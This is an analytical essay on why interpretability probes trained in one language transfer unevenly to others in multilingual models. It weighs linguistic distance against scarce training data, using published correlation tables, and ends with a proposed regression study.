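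Transfer also depended on direction. Probes trained on Khmer worked well on the other languages, but probes trained on those languages did not work well on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model learns extra, language-specific features for languages with plenty of text, and that a probe trained on such a language may rely on those features. In their data, capturing 95% of the variation in activations took 116 dimensions for English and 103 for Khmer. If this is right, an English-derived probe can fail on Khmer because it depends on features that the model never developed for Khmer, and this effect of scarce data can be mistaken for an effect of linguistic distance.

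A final experiment changed the data while keeping the languages the same. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, without telling it which questions were answerable. The probes' average accuracy across all languages rose by 2.3 percentage points at the best layer. More Khmer text might have improved transfer, as the scarcity explanation predicts, but the effect was not specific to Khmer. Probes trained on other languages also became much better on Chinese, which was not in the fine-tuning data and was not short of training data before it. Translation pairs also link two languages directly, so their effect may differ from the effect of the same amount of ordinary Khmer text.

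## Whether the answer depends on what the probe reads

Most of the evidence for linguistic distance comes from studies of grammar, such as those by Rahbar and by Boguraev and colleagues. Most of the evidence for scarce training data concerns meaning or behaviour, such as true statements, harmful requests and the assistant's persona. Both explanations could therefore be right. A language's distance from English might determine how well grammar probes transfer to it, while its share of the training data determines how well probes for meaning, truth or harm do.

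The proposal is plausible because languages differ in how they mark agreement, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful in all of them. A harmfulness probe might therefore work in any language where the model has trained on enough text to understand the request.

However, the studies also differ in the languages they test. Rahbar could use only languages that mark agreement on the verb, and most of the seventeen are European. Balani and Panda could translate harmful prompts into any language, including Amharic and Telugu. The concept therefore affects which languages researchers test, and that choice affects which explanation the results seem to support.

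### Low-level and high-level tasks

The idea goes back to work on task performance. In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R on five tasks in English and tested them in other languages. They called three tasks low-level: tagging parts of speech, recognising names, and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The two high-level tasks were judging whether one sentence entails another and answering questions about a passage.

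For each task, they correlated the scores in ten to fourteen languages with syntactic similarity to English, taken from URIEL, and with the amount of text in each language in the model's training data:

| Task | Similarity, mBERT | Amount of text, mBERT | Similarity, XLM-R | Amount of text, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Dependency parsing | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
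| Names | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Entailment | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Question answering | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Lauscher and colleagues concluded that structural similarity determines transfer in low-level tasks, while the amount of text is crucial in high-level ones. They suggest that a model needs more text to learn meanings than simpler structural patterns. *XTREME* (2020), a set of multilingual benchmarks, shows a similar contrast in mBERT, where the size of a language's Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.79 with entailment scores but only 0.36 with part-of-speech scores.

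The table supports only half of the proposal. The amount of text correlates more strongly with performance on the high-level tasks than on the grammar tasks, though the correlation for parsing in mBERT is nearly as strong. But syntactic similarity predicts entailment about as well as it predicts the grammar tasks, and better than the amount of text does. These figures suggest that data matters more for meaning than for grammar, but not that distance matters less for meaning.

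Even the contrast in the effect of data is uncertain with so few languages. If the samples are treated as independent, a gap as large as the one between 0.47 and 0.77 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take more than 60 languages per task. In XLM-R, the best single predictor of question-answering performance was similarity in the languages' sounds (0.85), although the model processes only text.

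The two groups of tasks also have only five languages in common. The entailment data includes Swahili and Urdu, where XLM-R lost the most accuracy, but the low-level tasks include neither, which could weaken their correlation with the amount of text. Two of the shared languages, Chinese and Turkish, allow a more direct comparison in mBERT. Both are distant from English, but Chinese has the larger Wikipedia, on which mBERT trained. The losses relative to English, in percentage points, were:

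| Language | Parts of speech | Parsing | Entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 38.0 | 43.9 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| Turkish | 35.9 | 46.0 | 20.6 | 34.2 |

The grammar losses are similar in Chinese and Turkish, while the meaning losses are smaller in Chinese, as the proposal predicts. But XLM-R does not show this pattern: its entailment losses were almost equal (11.0 in Chinese and 11.3 in Turkish), and its question answering losses were larger in Chinese (26.2, against 18.7 in Turkish). Hindi would be a useful third case, but its published low-level results are identical to those for Hebrew in all six combinations of task and model, so one set is probably a copying error.

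The type of task is also confounded with the method. For the low-level tasks, Lauscher and colleagues froze the model and trained only a classifier on its activations, which is close to an English-derived probe. For the high-level tasks, they fine-tuned the whole model, which changes the activations.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a small amount of training data from the target language. With 1,000 sentences, mBERT's average part-of-speech accuracy rose from 67.2% to 92.6%, close to its 95.8% in English. With 1,000 entailment examples, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 68.2%, compared with 82.8% in English. Without the English training, the same amount of data gave 92.6% on parts of speech but only 40.2% on entailment, where guessing would give about 33%. A thousand examples are too few to learn entailment, so the small gain is little evidence that the activations contain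 information about grammar but not meaning.

### Similarity measures in 263 languages

A much larger study, *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, covers 263 languages from 33 families. The researchers tested part-of-speech tagging and parsing with 70 training languages and 153 test languages, and classifying sentences into seven topics with 194 languages. They compared measures of similarity in grammar, sounds, basic vocabulary, family, location and written characters or words. For each test language, they calculated how well each measure predicted which training languages worked best.

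Syntactic similarity from URIEL was the best predictor for both parsing (an average correlation of 0.57) and part-of-speech tagging (0.37). For topics, the best predictor depended on the input. Overlap in three-letter sequences predicted best when the classifier received counts of short letter sequences (0.65). Similarity in basic vocabulary predicted best after the researchers converted all the text to Latin letters (0.61).

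In the third version, which is the closest to a probe, the researchers trained a small neural network on mBERT's frozen activations. No similarity measure had an average correlation above 0.27. Whether mBERT's training data included the languages mattered more. Average accuracy was 68% when the data included both the classifier's training language and the test language, 47% when it included only the test language, and 33% when it included neither.

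These correlations compare training languages for one test language at a time, so they cannot reveal how much the model's exposure to the test language matters. The researchers also fitted a regression that included that exposure. Its coefficients give the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a similarity measure rises from 0 to 1 or when the test language is one that mBERT trained on:

| Predictor | Parts of speech | Parsing | Topics, from mBERT |
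|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic similarity (URIEL) | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Grammatical similarity (Grambank) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Family relatedness | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Test language in mBERT's training data | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Grammatical similarity matters far more for parsing than for topics, as the proposal predicts. The proposal also predicts that data matters more for meaning than for grammar, but the difference was small. Training on the test language raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for parts of speech and 26 for topics. Lauscher and colleagues found that data did matter more for meaning, but that syntactic similarity mattered about equally for both kinds of task. The two studies therefore support different halves of the proposal.

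The regression treats training data only as a yes-or-no variable, and gaps in the typological databases reduced the test languages to 31 for the grammar tasks and 42 for topic classification. Topic classification is also an easy test of meaning, because a few key words can identify a topic.

The researchers also compared which pairs of languages transferred well in each task. The results for part-of-speech tagging and topic classification, both using mBERT, had a correlation of 0.64, while those for topic classification from mBERT and from letter sequences had a correlation of only 0.28. Changing the task therefore altered the pattern less than changing the input did. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between grammar and meaning, although data share and linguistic distance are correlated and could produce similar patterns for different reasons.

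### Script, morphology and word order

Which kind of distance matters may also depend on the task. Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (*Event Extraction in Basque*, 2024) studied three steps in finding events in text. In the sentence "Peter, the CEO of XYZ company, got married in Brazil", a model must find entities such as "Peter" and "Brazil", then the trigger "got married", then the arguments (who married and where). They fine-tuned XLM-R on matched amounts of labelled data in each training language, except that Spanish had fewer labelled arguments.

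For 72 language pairs, they regressed the scores on whether the two languages shared a script, a type of morphology, a basic word order, a region and a way of marking subjects and objects. A shared script helped in all three steps. Shared morphology helped with entities and triggers, which depend more on individual words, while shared word order helped with arguments, which depend more on sentence structure. For Basque, the best training languages for arguments were Korean and Turkish, which also put the verb last, but they beat Portuguese and English by only about one point.

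All three steps involve meaning, yet linguistic distance affected them all. A harmfulness probe might likewise lose accuracy when the script changes, even if syntactic distance has no effect, and a study that measured only syntactic distance would miss that loss. However, Zubillaga and colleagues left the amount of pretraining text out of their regression, and most of their languages with non-Latin scripts are also grammatically distant from the others.

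Word order may matter for grammar probes because it affects how a model represents the relations between words. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) represented each relation by subtracting one word's activation from the other's, for example an object's from its verb's. They measured how much the distributions of these differences diverged across 24 languages. Parsing accuracy fell more in transfer between languages whose distributions were further apart, and word-order features were the best predictors of that distance.

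The distances between these distributions also correlated at 0.80 with a measure of syntactic distance taken from formal linguistics. But the correlation was still 0.68 when Xu and colleagues kept mBERT's trained word vectors and randomised its other weights. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the word vectors and the texts rather than from grammar learned by the higher layers.

### Exceptions on both sides

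Linguistic distance seems to matter for more than grammar, since it also predicts how well a model trained on hate speech in one language recognises it in another. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested it on the other 13. Transfer correlated more strongly with typological similarity (0.46) than with overlap in when the posts were collected (0.35) or difference in dataset size (−0.19).

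Bokaei and colleagues did not test the effect of each language's share of pretraining data, which might explain some of that correlation. Their English, Spanish, German and French datasets also come from one earlier collection, which could make transfer among these languages easier. Similarity between languages also left much unexplained. For example, a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, about as well as one trained on Persian, although the languages are unrelated. They suggest that shared culture may help, because explicit slurs and threats transferred well while historical allusions did not. Cultural distance could affect harmfulness probes in the same way, and neither data share nor grammatical similarity measures it directly.

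Word meanings are another exception. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) reports that across ten models and six languages, linear maps between matching concepts worked best for typologically similar languages. Tiny Aya's entailment probes are a third exception, as their weights differed most for Japanese.

Data also seems to matter for grammar. Wang and colleagues found that grammaticality probes trained on other languages transferred less well than English-derived ones, and suggest that this is because English dominates the models' training data. Linguistic distance cannot easily explain this advantage, because the distance between two languages is the same in both directions. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* similarly links the strong transfer in Llama models to their multilingual training. Multilingual training does not explain the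 severe losses in Qwen3-4B, which also belongs to a multilingual family.

### One model, two probes

A direct test would train a grammar probe and a meaning probe on the same model, one whose developers have published its language mix. It would apply both probes to the same languages and relate each probe's transfer loss to a language's share of the training data and its distance from English. Researchers could start with the translated sentences used for topic classification, which already have topic labels in 194 languages, and add ungrammatical copies by deleting, inserting or shuffling words, as Wang and colleagues did in English. Both probes would then draw on the same sentences, so neither could do better because of better translations. Native speakers would have to check the altered sentences, because shuffling can leave a sentence grammatical in a language with free word order.

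The two probes should be about equally difficult in English, because an easy one could score well in almost every language, as the harmfulness probes did with easy negatives. Researchers would also need scores for both probes when trained and tested in the same language.

For each language t, they could then calculate the difference between the two losses and fit

Loss_grammar(t) − Loss_meaning(t) = a + b·share(t) + c·distance(t) + error

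Anything that raises both losses equally, such as poor tokenization, cancels out. If the proposal is right, c should be positive because distance adds more to the grammar loss than to the meaning loss, and b should be positive because a larger share of the data reduces the meaning loss more. If one cause affects both probes equally, b and c should both be near zero, and separate regressions for the two probes would show which cause it is.

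Afrikaans (close to English, with less text) and Japanese (the reverse) illustrate the predictions:

| Explanation | Grammar probe loses more on | Meaning probe loses more on |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce training data | Afrikaans | Afrikaans |
| Linguistic distance | Japanese | Japanese |
| Distance for grammar, data for meaning | Japanese | Afrikaans |

These two languages would not be enough. The sample would need many languages that are close to English but rare in the training data, such as Frisian and Luxembourgish, and many that are distant from English but common in the data, such as Korean and Turkish. It would also need languages that are both rare and distant.
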